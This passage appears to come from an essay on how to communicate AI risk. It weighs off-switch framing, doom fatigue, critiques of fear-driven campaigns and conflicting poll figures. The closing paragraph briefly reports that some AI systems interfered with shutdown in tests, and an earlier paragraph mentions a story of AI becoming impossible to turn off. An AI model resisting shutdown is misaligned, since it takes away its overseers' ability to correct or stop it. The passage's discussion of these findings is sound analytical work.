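An explanation can improve people's answers and still mislead them. The main danger of the tool draft is that it could falsely reassure readers. They may learn that a switch should be out of the system's reach and assume that one is already installed, or that people would always notice trouble in time to use it. FrameWorks' definition of AI as an unconscious computer process carries a similar risk. A test could check for this by asking readers what else has to go right for a switch to work.

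A frightening message may instead convince people that nothing can be done. Aventine's *AI Doomerism Has Gone Mainstream* suggests that "an IV drip of doom" may discourage the action it is meant to prompt. Wilson's story of gradual loss of control ends when turning AI off has become very difficult or impossible. Its readers still reported the largest rise in support for regulation, so they had not given up, at least when asked a few minutes later. Wilson did not ask whether they thought regulation would work. The radon example suggests naming the danger and the remedy together. A warning about AI would then also describe the kind of off switch that companies could build and people could demand.

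Some people will suspect that any warning is hype. The conservatives who were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei may have wondered why anyone would sell a product they consider so dangerous. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He thinks the resulting fears will lead to harmful regulation, as he says they did with nuclear power.

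Ng's criticism applies to any campaign that chooses its claims by how well they frighten people. The mental models approach is less open to it because its content is what experts know and readers have missed. But somebody still has to decide which experts to consult and which mistakes matter, so a communicator should say who paid for the work and what they want.

Claims that go beyond the evidence are easy for sceptics to attack. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* attacks a lecture for repeating three times what the article calls a false claim, that half of more than 700 leading researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. One of Wilson's texts stated that people who know more about AI are generally more worried about catastrophe, though polls are inconsistent on this.

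Research on messages contains conflicting claims about whether public concern over losing control of AI is falling. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the Seismic Foundation found this concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, write that it is steady at around 60%. The figures may come from different questions, but a campaigner who quotes only one of them will misrepresent public opinion.

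An accurate warning would be that some AI systems interfered with shutdown in some tests, and that the results depended heavily on the instructions the systems were given. "AI refuses to be switched off" is more memorable, but people who believe it may change their minds the next time they close a chatbot without any resistance.
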